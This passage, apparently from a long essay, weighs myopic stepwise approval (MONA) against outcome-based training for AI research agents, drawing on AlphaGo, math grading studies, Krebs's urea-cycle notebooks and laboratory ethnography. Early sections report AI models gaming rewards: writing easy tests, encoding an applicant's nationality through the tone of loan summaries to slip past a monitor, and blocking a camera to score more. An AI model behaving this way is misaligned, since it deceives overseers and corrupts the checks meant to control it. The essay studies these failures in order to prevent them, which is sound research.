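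Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write easy tests. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA-trained model earned less measured reward and wrote better programs. It also tried writing easy tests during training, but it got no extra reward at the step when it wrote them, so it did not learn to prefer them. The researchers had told both models to be bad programmers because they would otherwise have had little to learn.

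The loan task tested for hidden reasoning. The model summarised a loan application and then decided from the summary alone whether to accept it. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had set up the data so that the applicant's income and expenses gave the right decision 70% of the time and nationality gave it every time. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3).

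The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above that, and the monitor rarely flagged it. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It praised the finances and stable job of a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it described the same margin as worrying. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

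The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole earns a point, so the agent can score more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. Agents trained to maximize reward over enough future steps learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

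None of these was a discovery task. The programming problems had known solutions, the researchers had written the rule behind the loan decisions, and it is obvious how to push a box into a hole. The tasks were also short, with only two steps in each of the language-model experiments. The team had tried more realistic settings, but at the time found it hard to get multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models at all. The results are good evidence that MONA removes a reason to cheat, but much weaker evidence about whether a model trained with it can find something its overseer doesn't know.

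### How good the overseer's forecasts must be

For Camera Dropbox, the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already did the job perfectly, then added random errors to imitate a fallible overseer. The agent behaved better when the overseer's forecasts were more accurate. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a setting at which the agent usually did the job without cheating. But as the errors grew, the agent had to look further ahead, making up for poor forecasts by learning more from what actually happened.

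This is mildly good news for research, because heads of laboratories forecast badly and may not need to forecast well. But the experiment tested random errors around the right answer, not a consistent bias against whatever looks unfamiliar. A bad overseer can also be worse than none, since the agent with no approval cheated less than agents with very unreliable approval, although it needed to look further ahead to do the job.

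The researchers also tried basing approval on an actual result instead of a forecast. After the model wrote its loan summary, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and approval of the summary depended on whether that decision was right. The training was still myopic, but the model again cheated by slanting its summaries by nationality, and the frozen copy responded to the slant even though nobody had trained it to. An overseer who runs the experiment first and then approves the step that led to a good result brings back the problem she was trying to avoid.

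Real overseers will also have to hand much of the scoring to trained models. Heath (2026) tried this on the box-pushing task in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath first confirmed the published result using data that the MONA team had released, without rerunning the training. The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time and did the job properly 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent with perfect approval never cheated and did the job 99.9% of the time.

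Heath then trained two simple models on examples of play. One predicted whether a step would lead to proper behaviour, and the other predicted whether it would lead to cheating. Heath used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best agent trained this way never cheated either, but it did the job only 11.9% of the time. It had about 1,500 steps of training, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and longer training might have made it competent or taught it to cheat. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the learned approval was safe or too weak to teach anything.

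### Six ways to arrive at approval

How much a research agent could try depends on where its approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues list six possible sources, roughly from safest to least safe. To see what each would permit, we can imagine an AI agent in place of the biologist with the odd control reading, proposing a week's follow-up.

In the strictest arrangement, the overseer imagines finishing the project herself and approves the follow-up if it would help her do so. The agent could investigate the reading if she would know how to use the result. It would get no reward for starting a method that only the agent could finish, even if it explained the method clearly.

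She could instead estimate how useful the step would be if the agent continued the project. The agent could then propose work beyond her own skill, as long as she could see why it might help. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. It is also the closest of the six to what the head of a laboratory does when a postdoc who is more skilled at the bench asks to try something.

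An overseer who can't judge the proposal could commission a research team or open a prediction market. This would let the agent pursue an idea that only a few specialists understood. But forecasters may predict a high score without mentioning how the agent will get it. In the loan task, traders might notice that the summaries were slanted, correctly forecast good results, and so reward the agent for slanting them. If a market on the biologist's follow-up paid out on a published paper, traders could likewise profit from forecasting publication whether or not the effect was real.

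The overseer could also take over after the agent's step, finish the project herself in a realistic simulator or in the real world, and reward the step according to how well she did. This would help discovery a great deal, because the agent could earn credit for a follow-up whose importance nobody had foreseen, provided that a competent scientist given the week's results would go on to find the effect. But scoring one step would take a whole project. The arrangement is also close to the one that failed in the loan task, where the frozen model filled the overseer's role. An agent could learn to leave results that nudged her toward an impressive but false conclusion.

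If the agent itself finishes the project in the simulator, it could learn any strategy that works there, including ones no human could follow. This might suit aircraft wing design, because engineers know the physics and need only to find the best shape. It would be much less useful to the biologist. A simulator built from known biology would probably show nothing happening in the control dish, because the effect she hopes to find is not part of known biology.

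Finally, the overseer could let the agent complete the project in the real world and calculate the approval from the result. The agent could try anything, but this amounts to ordinary outcome-based training and has no safety benefit. Farquhar and colleagues left others to find out which arrangement best balances "safety and creativity".

Heath thinks the choice is especially awkward in science. An overseer who rewards statistically significant results will teach an agent to select favorable data and stop experiments when the results look significant. An overseer who rewards only compliance with a preregistered plan may restrict the agent too much for it to discover anything. One option between these is to score an experiment by its value of information, before the overseer knows the result. The agent would then gain nothing from a false positive, and the overseer could still approve exploratory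 steps. Nobody has yet reported results from training a research agent this way, and the approach depends on how well the overseer can judge what would be informative.

### Move 37

The best-known example of what an approving human might miss comes from AlphaGo, a program that DeepMind built to play the board game Go. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the program combined two neural networks, one that chose moves and one that predicted the winner from a given position. It learned first from human games and then by playing against versions of itself. In March 2016, it won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles.

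At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo turned away from a group of stones in the lower half of the board and placed a black stone elsewhere, just beneath a single white one. Cade Metz reported in *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google’s AI Play Go* (2016) that the move seemed unconnected to what had come before and Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply. Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

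Professional commentators at first took move 37 for a mistake. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) calls the move decisive and says that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine for calculating probabilities, but he said the move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

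Observers outside the company agreed that the move was good, but not all of them thought it decided the game. The professional An Younggil called it rare and intriguing, but admired Lee's answer and thought control of the game shifted several times afterwards. A later program, KataGo, analysed the game for AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). It would have played one other exchange first and then made the same move.

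Farquhar and colleagues think move 37 would have been "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised human experts. An agent could learn such a move from approval only if the overseer rated it above every ordinary alternative. An overseer who shared the commentators' first reaction would have taught the agent to avoid the move.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an estimate of how often a human would play the move, not how often a human would approve of it, so it makes the case look stronger than it is. Fan Hui, the European champion who had helped the AlphaGo team prepare, was also puzzled at first, but said that after about ten seconds he saw how the stone fitted with the others. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that Google also rated at 1 in 10,000, and it won him the game. People can evidently find some very unlikely moves and see the point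 of others soon after they are played.

But seeing the point of a move is easier than rating it the best on the board. Fan also knew that a very strong program had chosen this one. An overseer training a Go program from scratch would see the same move played by a beginner, among thousands of bad moves that looked just as odd. If she only had to approve the trained AlphaGo's moves before it played them, she might well have allowed move 37. But if AlphaGo had been trained on her approval, it would probably never have proposed the move.

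AlphaGo's evaluation of the move was similar to approval in MONA. Its second network predicted a game's final result from a position, as the overseer is supposed to do for a research step. The network could predict well because it had been trained on the results of a vast number of finished games, but the overseer in MONA needs another basis for her predictions.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, draw a general lesson from cases like this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that rewarding an agent according to an expert's opinion of its actions usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on its performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues. They say it should learn instead from signals that arise from its environment. MONA's second proof shows that an agent trained on an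 expert's approval can outperform her, but Silver and Sutton are right that its performance is still limited by what she can recognize as good.

Their argument is strongest where the environment gives a signal that nobody can fake. Go has an exact score, so AlphaGo's win after a baffling move was real, and more practice could only make the program better at winning. The loan model also scored well by a method nobody had noticed, but its high score meant that it had learned to discriminate without getting caught. Most of science is somewhere between these two cases. Curing patients would be real evidence that a drug works, but a laboratory usually has to rely on a blot or a p-value, and an agent can improve either one without discovering anything. An overseer who doesn't understand why a step worked can't tell from the score alone whether it was a real advance, like move 37, or a way of gaming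 the measure, like a slanted summary.

Parts of science do have something like an exact score. Hassabis says AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind program that searches for better algorithms, had its own move 37 when it found a new way to multiply matrices. Anyone can check whether such a method gives the right answers and count the operations it uses. For work like this, the Go analogy holds well, and rejecting every odd-looking step would throw away good results for little gain in safety.

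The analogy also has a limit that helps the defenders of approval. Hassabis thinks true invention would require an AI to invent a game as deep and as worthy of study as Go, not just a new strategy for it. There is no exact score for that, so somebody would have to judge whether the game was worth playing, and players might take years to find out. Outcome-based training easily beats human judgement when the goal is to win an existing game. But if the task is to pose a new problem or decide which phenomenon is interesting, the reward has to come from human judgement anyway, and it is less clear that approving the steps loses much.

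### Grading steps or answers in mathematics

Developers have compared the two kinds of grading most directly in mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a 2022 paper by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, tested both on school word problems. Models trained on final answers got about as many answers right as models trained on human judgements of each step, with much less human labelling, but they more often reached right answers through bad reasoning. Getting the reasoning right as well required step-by-step feedback or a learned grader that imitated it. The researchers' best system made reasoning errors in 3.4% of the solutions that had correct answers, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system.

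A year later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage on harder, competition-style problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions that a model had written. The team trained one model on these labels to grade steps, and another to grade whole solutions by their final answers. Each grader picked the most promising of 1,860 attempts at each problem. The step grader picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, and the answer grader for 72.4%.

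These results encouraged people who wanted to supervise reasoning rather than outcomes, but they are not evidence for MONA. Lightman's team used the grader to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Its labellers also had an easier job than MONA's overseer, because they mostly had to say whether a step was correct, and a correct step can still lead nowhere. Farquhar and colleagues add that step grades do not prevent cheating if training still gives early steps credit for later rewards. The loan model received a grade for its first step and still learned to cheat while satisfying the monitor.

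In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a report on its reasoning model R1 that listed step grading among the company's unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek gave three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because models judge this unreliably and people can't label enough steps. Third, when a trained model does the grading, the system being trained learns to exploit it, so the developers have to keep retraining the grader. DeepSeek acknowledged that a step grader could help rank finished answers, but found that the benefit did not justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

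DeepSeek instead rewarded an early version, R1-Zero, for correct final answers and for using the right format. Its score on a demanding American school competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. As training went on, the model wrote longer solutions, rechecked its work, and tried other approaches when one failed. Nobody had rewarded these habits directly, but training reinforced them because they led to more correct answers. This is the strongest evidence in the mathematics work for the critics of stepwise approval, because abandoning one approach for another is a small exploratory step. A grader that marks each line right or wrong could easily penalise a failed attempt that helped the model rule out an approach.

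DeepSeek's objections are mostly about the resources required and unreliable graders, though, and they apply less strongly to larger steps. An overseer who approved a plan such as "try induction, and if that fails look for a counterexample" would not have to judge whether each line of the proof was correct, and the model could fail at induction without departing from the plan. None of these experiments tested this kind of approval.

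Developers now commonly train mathematics models on results that a program can check. Hassabis describes how AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, learned to prove formal statements with the reinforcement learning and search methods of AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero. Some developers still grade the reasoning, because a right answer doesn't guarantee a sound argument and many theorems have no numerical answer to compare. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported training DeepSeekMath-V2 with a second model that scored whole proofs for rigour. But that grader evaluates the finished proof, so it doesn't restrict the steps the prover takes to find it. MONA's designers did not recommend their method for the systems of 2025, because they thought those systems were still too weak to justify the loss in performance.

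The comparisons by Uesato, Lightman and DeepSeek all used problems with known answers, so none of them tested discovery. AI systems proved open conjectures in 2026, but nobody appears to have given a similar problem to a system trained only on approval. The benefit of such a system would also be unusually hard to show in mathematics, because a formal proof can be checked. An overseer who insists on understanding each step gives up some speed and gets little extra assurance that the theorem is true.

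## Hans Krebs and the urea cycle: a discovery followed through its laboratory notebooks

None of the training experiments required an AI to find something that nobody knew. The history of science can supply that test if the record shows what a scientist knew at each step, and for one famous discovery it nearly does. In 1931 and 1932 Hans Krebs, a young German doctor, and Kurt Henseleit, a medical student working under him, found out how the liver makes urea. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science reports that the complete notebooks of both men survive, and the historian Frederic Holmes reconstructed the work from them and from interviews with Krebs many years later. Krebs didn't need permission for each experiment, so the case is only an indirect test of stepwise approval, but we can ask at each point what a sensible supervisor would have known and said.

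### A known product and an unknown route

When the body breaks down amino acids, the building blocks of protein, it releases their nitrogen as ammonia, which is poisonous. The liver turns the ammonia into harmless urea. In 1931 biochemists knew this, but not which reactions turned one into the other. According to a biography of Krebs published by Dr. Falk Pharma, nobody, including Krebs, had a testable hypothesis about the mechanism.

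Krebs did have a technique that nobody had yet tried on this problem. He had spent four years in the Berlin laboratory of Otto Warburg, who studied living tissue in slices 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres thick. Grinding tissue wrecks the structures inside its cells and quickly destroys substances they need. A slice keeps 10 to 20 layers of whole cells and is still thin enough for oxygen and nutrients to soak in.

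Krebs worked out beforehand whether the liver slices would make enough urea to measure. A person on an ordinary diet makes about 30 grams a day. If the liver weighs 1.5 kilograms, each gram makes about 0.8 milligrams an hour, so 60 milligrams of slices would make about 0.05 milligrams an hour. To measure so little, Krebs used an enzyme that splits urea into ammonia and carbon dioxide. In weak acid, the ammonia stays in solution while the carbon dioxide escapes and raises the pressure in a closed flask. Warburg's pressure gauge could measure this rise quickly and precisely.

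### What a supervisor would have said

Siegfried Thannhauser, who ran the clinic in Freiburg where Krebs worked, could easily have approved the project. Urea matters in liver and kidney disease, the technique had worked on other problems, and the arithmetic came out right.

The liver slices soon made urea from added ammonia, but Krebs kept adjusting the fluid around them until they made it about as fast as a whole liver does. Earlier researchers had matched only the acidity and overall saltiness of blood plasma. Krebs added phosphate, sulphate and magnesium at the levels found in blood serum. A supervisor in a hurry might have asked why he was still adjusting salts when he already had his urea. He had a good reason, because a damaged slice might have lost part of the process he was looking for.

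Zouhar (2013), in *Jak Krebs přišel na syntézu močoviny*, describes the original aims of the search as modest. Krebs wanted to know whether the rate of urea production depended on which amino acid the liver was breaking down, and whether the nitrogen always had to be released as ammonia first. He and Henseleit gave the liver slices one candidate substance after another, singly and in mixtures, and measured the urea. Thannhauser would probably have found this dull but reasonable. He would have had no special reason to pick out ornithine, an amino acid that isn't a building block of protein.

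This is the difficulty Byrnes's aeroplane auditor had with the bolts. One proposal matters, and the rest look just like it. The difficulty did no harm in Freiburg because the tests needed few resources and Krebs could run the whole list. He needed approval for the list as a whole, not for ornithine in particular. If each of 20 substances had an independent 5% chance of showing something interesting, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Krebs later said that a scientist needs luck, but that doing more experiments makes luck more likely.

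The liver slices made urea fastest when given ornithine and ammonia together. Nobody had predicted this result, which came from one of the most routine steps in the project, and the whole discovery grew out of it.

Following up the ornithine result was an easy decision, at least for the first week. A cautious supervisor would have suggested ordinary explanations. The liver might simply be using the nitrogen in the ornithine, or the ornithine might be contaminated with arginine, a related amino acid. Biochemists had known for years that the liver enzyme arginase splits arginine into ornithine and urea. Krebs later admitted that he took several weeks to see that this reaction was relevant to his result, and he needed further weeks of work to explain it. Thannhauser would probably have been more likely to withhold approval over these weeks than over any single experiment, since he would have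 had to keep renewing it for a puzzle Krebs could not yet explain. In Krebs's favour, the effect was large and he could produce it whenever he liked.

The most informative measurement used very little ornithine. Ornithine and urea each have two nitrogen atoms per molecule, so if ornithine merely supplied nitrogen, one molecule of it could make at most one molecule of urea. Krebs found that one molecule of ornithine was enough to make 20 of urea. Those 20 contain 40 nitrogen atoms, so at least 38 had come from somewhere else, and the ammonia was the obvious source. Ornithine was acting like a catalyst, which takes part in a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. Any supervisor could have seen the point of this test in advance, because either result would show whether ornithine was an ingredient or a catalyst.

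This was the first moment at which anyone could state the idea of a cycle with good evidence behind it. A catalyst forms a temporary compound and is then released. If the temporary compound was arginine, arginase would do the releasing, and the liver only had to turn ornithine back into arginine:

$$\text{ornithine}+2\,\mathrm{NH_3}+\mathrm{CO_2}\rightarrow\text{arginine}+2\,\mathrm{H_2O}$$

$$\text{arginine}+\mathrm{H_2O}\rightarrow\text{ornithine}+\text{urea}$$

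When the two equations are added together, ammonia and carbon dioxide become urea and water, and the ornithine cancels out. A very perceptive reader of the notebooks might have guessed this a few weeks sooner from the ornithine effect and arginase alone, and the Max Planck Institute notes that the general idea of metabolic cycles already existed. But before the ornithine effect was found, no supervisor could have set the cycle as a goal. Even Krebs and Henseleit's paper announcing the discovery gave only the equations, according to the Dr. Falk Pharma biography, and the familiar circular diagram came later.

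Krebs needed nobody's approval to have the idea, because having it was not an experiment. Byrnes's training scheme also lets the AI think unreviewed between proposals, so the AI could have such an insight too. The overseer would judge only the action the AI then proposed, and Krebs's next proposal did look odd.

Four molecules are very unlikely to come together in a single reaction, so there had to be an intermediate between ornithine and arginine. Krebs sketched possible compounds on paper and arrived at citrulline, which chemists had recently found in watermelons and in bacteria, neither of which was known to make urea. Joining ornithine to carbon dioxide and one ammonia, and removing water, gives citrulline, and adding one more ammonia makes arginine. Krebs wrote to citrulline's discoverers, Dankwart Ackermann and Mitsunori Wada, and asked for samples. Requesting a substance from watermelons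 for a liver laboratory was the strangest step in the project, but the sketch made it one of the easiest to understand. When Krebs gave the slices citrulline and ammonia, they made urea rapidly.

Biochemists took up the result at once, although nobody could check it as a computer checks a proof. Later tests gave conflicting results. Paigen (1951) describes one in which researchers injected ornithine and citrulline into dogs and saw no effect on urea, and another in which ornithine doubled the rate of urea production in liver slices and citrulline tripled it. The contrary findings did not last, but biochemists took 25 years to work out fully how the liver converts ornithine to arginine.

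All this supports the defenders of stepwise approval, with one reservation. The notebooks show what Krebs did each day, but some of his reasons come from a memoir and interviews given decades later. By then he knew which experiments had mattered, and people tend to remember their reasons as tidier than they were.

### The search as a set of rules

If sensible local decisions were enough, it should be possible to write them down. Deepak Kulkarni, a computer scientist, and Herbert Simon, a psychologist and one of the founders of AI research, tried this with KEKADA, a program they based on Holmes's history. They described it in *The processes of scientific discovery* (1988).

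KEKADA has no laboratory. It proposes an experiment along with a range for the expected result, and a user types in what happened. A result inside the range makes the program more or less confident in its current hypothesis. A result outside the range counts as a surprise, for example if ornithine and ammonia should yield between 2 and 10 units of urea and they yield 20. The program then drops whatever it was doing and makes the surprise its new subject. Kulkarni and Simon (1990), in *Experimentation in Machine Discovery*, describe the main rules it then applies. In the urea project they lead to experiments like these:

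| Rule | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Try to make the effect bigger | Change one condition at a time, such as the acidity |
| Find out how general it is | Replace ornithine with other amino acids |
| Find out which ingredients it needs | Leave out the ornithine, then the ammonia |
| Divide the process into parts | If alanine yields too little urea, test each stage of its breakdown separately |
| If ornithine may be a catalyst, use less of it | Add a trace of ornithine and see whether much urea still forms |
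| If B may lie between A and C, compare their speeds | See whether citrulline yields urea faster than ornithine does |

The program rediscovered the urea cycle using rules of this kind. Kulkarni and Simon also follow the program through another of Krebs's discoveries, from 1933, which changed direction more often. It began with the surprising finding that ornithine gives off ammonia in kidney slices. Attempts to enlarge the effect failed. The program moved on to other amino acids, and after four of them also gave off ammonia, it treated the effect as general. It then tested whether the reaction used oxygen, choosing the amino acid alanine because it is cheap and reactive.

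The reaction did use oxygen, but glutamic acid yielded less of the expected product than the other amino acids, so the program switched to studying that. It proposed adding arsenite, a poison that blocks some reactions, and predicted that the amount of ammonia would not change, but it rose. After a false start with related acids, the program tested whether glutamic acid was combining with ammonia and using it up. The test showed that it was, and that the product was glutamine, which nobody had known to play any part in metabolism.

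An overseer could have approved each of these steps without knowing about glutamine. Each rule uses only the latest surprise and the knowledge already in the program, and an overseer would have the same information. The program is better evidence than an anecdote that locally sensible steps can add up to a discovery, although Kulkarni and Simon already knew what Krebs had discovered when they wrote the rules.

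Kulkarni and Simon had a partial answer to the objection that KEKADA's rules relied on hindsight. Of the 43 rules, 28 apply to any science, the other 15 are specific to a field such as biochemistry, and none is specific to urea. The program used 31 of them on more than one problem, and it also rediscovered electromagnetic induction and the structure of ordinary alcohol, so the rules work for more than one result. But Kulkarni and Simon took them from the behaviour of scientists who had succeeded, on problems whose answers are in textbooks. The steps behind the rules attracted attention because they had turned out well, whereas MONA never rewards a step for its outcome.

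Hindsight also shaped KEKADA's vocabulary. According to the biography, thinking of ornithine as a catalyst finally let Krebs solve the problem after weeks of being stuck. Kulkarni and Simon built "is a catalyst" into KEKADA as one of its kinds of hypothesis, so the program could try it without first having to realise, as Krebs did, that it was worth trying for a substance that wasn't a catalyst in the ordinary sense.

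The rule of dropping everything to pursue a surprise is also questionable. Kulkarni and Simon call it counterintuitive but say it works well in the fields they examined. However, laboratories often get surprising results, and many come from bad reagents or handling errors. A scientist who followed the rule strictly might never finish anything. We can't infer from Krebs's success how often the same habit led other people nowhere, which a supervisor needs to know when deciding whether to allow a detour.

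Kulkarni and Simon concluded that the program in its existing form "would not be a good experimental scientist", because real scientists draw on many more rules and far more knowledge.

### Discovery as ordinary problem solving

Simon generalises from work like this in *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* (1995), arguing that first-rate discoveries come from the same mental processes as any other problem solving. Scientists search through hypotheses and experiments, using rules of thumb to keep the search small, and they notice cues that their knowledge has prepared them to recognise. One such cue is a surprise. A good scientist first finds the limits of the surprising effect and then looks for its cause, as Krebs did with ornithine and Alexander Fleming did with the mould that killed his bacteria.

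Besides histories and programs, Simon pointed to laboratory studies in which people repeat past discoveries. In one, experimenters gave 14 college students the numbers behind Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year. Four students found the law without knowing what the numbers represented. But the experimenters had already chosen the right two columns and told the students to look for a formula, both of which Kepler had to decide for himself.

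If Simon is right, stepwise approval should do little harm to science, because an overseer can follow ordinary problem solving. But his account also implies that to recognize a surprising result, she must know enough to have expected something else. Thannhauser could have seen why 20 units of urea mattered, but an overseer who knew less than the system she was judging would have to rely on it to tell her that the result was strange.

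Philosophers in the tradition of Karl Popper had long denied that a method for having new ideas could exist. Simon replied that his rules improve a scientist's chances but guarantee nothing, and he described science as a gambling game. A more awkward challenge came from a second team, which agreed with him that discovery follows rules. Working closely from the notebooks, the team built its own simulation of the same discovery, the Urea Modeler, and judged KEKADA rather harshly. If two programs with different rules can both arrive at the urea cycle, arriving there is weak evidence that either one describes how Krebs thought. This matters less for stepwise approval than it did for Simon, since an overseer needs only some sensible route to the result, not the one Krebs took.

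Other researchers in the field wanted programs that found something new, complaining that reproducing past discoveries would never persuade anyone who doubted that computers could make them. Simon admitted that such cases were "all too rare". He also admitted that the theory came from studying successful scientists. "Bunglers, or the unproductive, may proceed quite differently", he wrote, and hardly anyone had studied them. Without such studies, nobody can say whether Krebs's rules set him apart or whether many other biochemists in Germany followed the same rules and discovered nothing.

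### Choosing urea

The KEKADA program starts from a surprise that somebody gives it. In its description of the ornithine experiment, the tissue-slice method is just one of the settings. Before the point where the program starts, Krebs had already chosen a problem that people cared about and that suited a tool few others had.

Simon advised scientists to pick a problem only if they had a "secret weapon" for it, such as a technique their competitors lacked. He thought that great discoveries often have to wait for a new instrument or a new way to represent the problem, and that people invent these through the same ordinary kind of search. He may be right, but KEKADA doesn't show it. Inventing an instrument or representation is also a much larger step for an overseer to judge than testing another amino acid.

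Krebs's career suggests that approval is riskier at this scale. In Berlin he had worked only on questions that directly interested Warburg, whose style he later called "autocratic rule at its best". The work was good, and some of it contributed to the research for which Warburg won a Nobel Prize in 1931, but it did little to advance Krebs's interest in the chemistry of metabolism. Warburg then dismissed him, wrote him lukewarm references and suggested that he would do better as a doctor. Krebs was first able to choose his own subject in Freiburg, and he found the urea cycle within about a year of arriving there.

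Nobody knows whether Warburg would have rejected a proposal to study urea. He was as expert an overseer as Krebs could have had and had taught him the technique, yet he misjudged what Krebs could do with it. He changed his mind after seeing the result, and at his suggestion Max Planck signed an invitation for Krebs to return to Berlin and lecture on it.

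## Molecular biology laboratories observed at work: who approves what

Krebs didn't have to ask permission for his experiments, and historians know some of his reasons for them only from his recollections decades later. In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar avoided both problems by recording scientists as they discussed unfinished work with the people in charge of it.

### A year of recorded meetings

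For *How scientists think* (1997), Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university to find out where new ideas came from. Many came from the weekly laboratory meeting, where one scientist presented recent results and everyone else, from the group leader to the technicians, could ask questions and suggest experiments. Dunbar taped the meetings, interviewed the presenters before and after, and followed 19 projects. In one laboratory, two of the four projects he had picked led to discoveries that neither he nor the scientists had expected when he began.

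He later extended the work to eight laboratories and more than 50 hours of recordings. *“On-Line” Inductive Reasoning in Scientific Laboratories* (1997) reports that the tapes were necessary because scientists forgot key parts of their own reasoning within two days and were surprised when they read the transcripts. He also found that many of these reasoning steps never reach the laboratory notebooks, so the reconstruction of Krebs's work should be treated with some caution.

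Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker sorted 70 findings from four meetings of one laboratory. The scientists had predicted 22 of them and had expected something different in 18 cases. The other 30 came from exploratory work, for which the scientists had no prediction. A leading laboratory evidently doesn't require its scientists to predict success for everything they try. But all 70 findings came from only six experiments, so approving one experiment meant approving about a dozen conditions at once. An extra dish in an experiment that is going ahead anyway is much easier to approve than a separate project with no predicted result.

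### Error first, finding later

Real laboratories get surprising results too often to stop other work and pursue each one, the way the program KEKADA did. In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (2004), Jonathan Fugelsang, Courtney Stein and colleagues, including Dunbar, analysed 12 meetings of three molecular biology laboratories. The laboratories' scientists discussed 28 projects, 165 experiments and 417 results, and 223 of the results (53%) went against their predictions.

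The scientists at first suspected a problem with the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature, for 196 of the 223 surprising results and considered a theoretical explanation for only 27. They followed up 154 of the surprises by repeating the experiment, changing the method or running similar controls. The surprise recurred in 84 cases, and the scientists then offered a theoretical explanation for 51 of those and blamed the method for 33.

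About a third of the follow-ups (51 of 154) ended with the scientists revising their theory, which gives a rough idea of the odds a laboratory head faces when someone asks to follow up an odd result. That rate is well above the one-in-ten chance assumed earlier for the biologist's control reading, but the scientists chose which surprises to pursue, and a revised theory may still be wrong or unimportant.

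The figures support the case for stepwise approval, because they show how a laboratory can deal with a result whose value nobody knows yet. The first request is only to run the experiment again, which is cheap and easy to justify. If the surprise recurs, the next request has better evidence behind it, so nobody has to recognise a discovery at first sight. But the scientists didn't follow up the other 69 surprises, and no one knows what they missed. Dunbar found that scientists paid attention to surprises that came late in a project or contradicted a central belief of the field, and ignored those that came early and contradicted only a minor assumption made to get the experiment to work.

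He had also reported that scientists in one laboratory made little attempt to explain surprises away, which is hard to reconcile with 196 methodological excuses out of 223. Perhaps looking for a fault in the method is a way of taking a result seriously. Members of that laboratory other than the presenter didn't ignore the surprises, since their discussions included 176 exchanges about unexpected findings and 23 about expected ones.

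Fugelsang and colleagues then tested 32 people, who judged whether a red pill made patients happy. Everyone did this several times. In some rounds they first read a plausible account of how the pill might work, in others they read that it acted on bacteria with no link to mood, and in the rest they read that its ingredients were unknown. Each person saw 40 patients' results for each combination of theory and data. The strength of the data was the difference

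$$\Delta P=P(\text{happy}\mid\text{red pill})-P(\text{happy}\mid\text{blue pill}),$$

which was either 0.7 or 0.3. People gave strong data less weight when the theory made an effect implausible, although this bias had shrunk by the fortieth patient. They were quicker to give up on an effect they had expected than to accept one they hadn't. An overseer with the same habit would be hardest to persuade when an AI had found an effect that current theory gave no reason to expect, which is what many discoveries look like at first.

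### How colleagues change the next step

Dunbar taped a meeting where one of the discoveries happened. He disguised the diseases to protect the laboratory. A postdoc was studying two kinds of immune cell, one known to cause disease in the heart and the other in the joints. Everyone expected each kind to go to its own organ, but both had turned up in both places. The director asked how this had happened, and the postdoc didn't know. The director then asked what the two kinds had in common that could let them into the heart. The postdoc remembered a colleague's experiments and suggested a chemical feature they shared.

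Other people joined in, and the group realised that one process let the cells into an organ and another started the disease there, though it had been treating the two as one. Everyone shouted with excitement. Dunbar asked the postdoc four times over the next nine months how the discovery had come about, and the postdoc never recalled the analogies or that other people had done part of the reasoning.

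The experiment behind this was a simple comparison that any competent overseer could have approved. The director also went beyond approval by asking the second question, which helped produce the idea. Critics could reply that the director was an expert in the same diseases and had a room full of other experts to help.

Colleagues often corrected a presenter's conclusions before anyone acted on them. In an HIV laboratory, a postdoc drew 11 conclusions from five sets of findings, and colleagues narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of the 11. An earlier paper by Dunbar, quoted in the blog post *how real science labs work* (2014), found that less experienced scientists were more willing to hold on to a hypothesis. It also found that a colleague's question could force a scientist to think about the research at a different level.

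A more ordinary meeting, at a Canadian immunology laboratory, shows what approving a step involves. Baker and Dunbar (1996) analysed it in *Constraints on the experimental design process in real-world science*. A graduate student, whom they call Ellen, was trying to make a probe stick to particular cells in a piece of tissue, but the technique had never worked for her. She proposed several changes, including using frozen tissue instead of the chemically preserved tissue she had been using.

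The group leader asked Ellen whether she had a positive control, meaning cells already known to give a signal. Without one, a blank result could mean either that her hypothesis was wrong or that the technique had failed again. Ellen wanted to concentrate on the tissue first, but the leader called the control the bare minimum. The leader also doubted that frozen tissue was worth the trouble, because a laboratory the leader admired got good results with preserved tissue. The leader admitted that this doubt was partly personal bias.

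Some of the leader's objections rested on missing information. Ellen already had the frozen tissue, so she had done most of the extra work. The leader had feared ten separate experiments, but Ellen planned to combine the changes in one or two, which made sense because each run took five or six weeks to produce a result. She went ahead with the frozen tissue despite the group's reservations.

Like Byrnes's aeroplane auditor, the leader lacked context. But the leader knew the technique well enough to get most of that context by asking a few questions.

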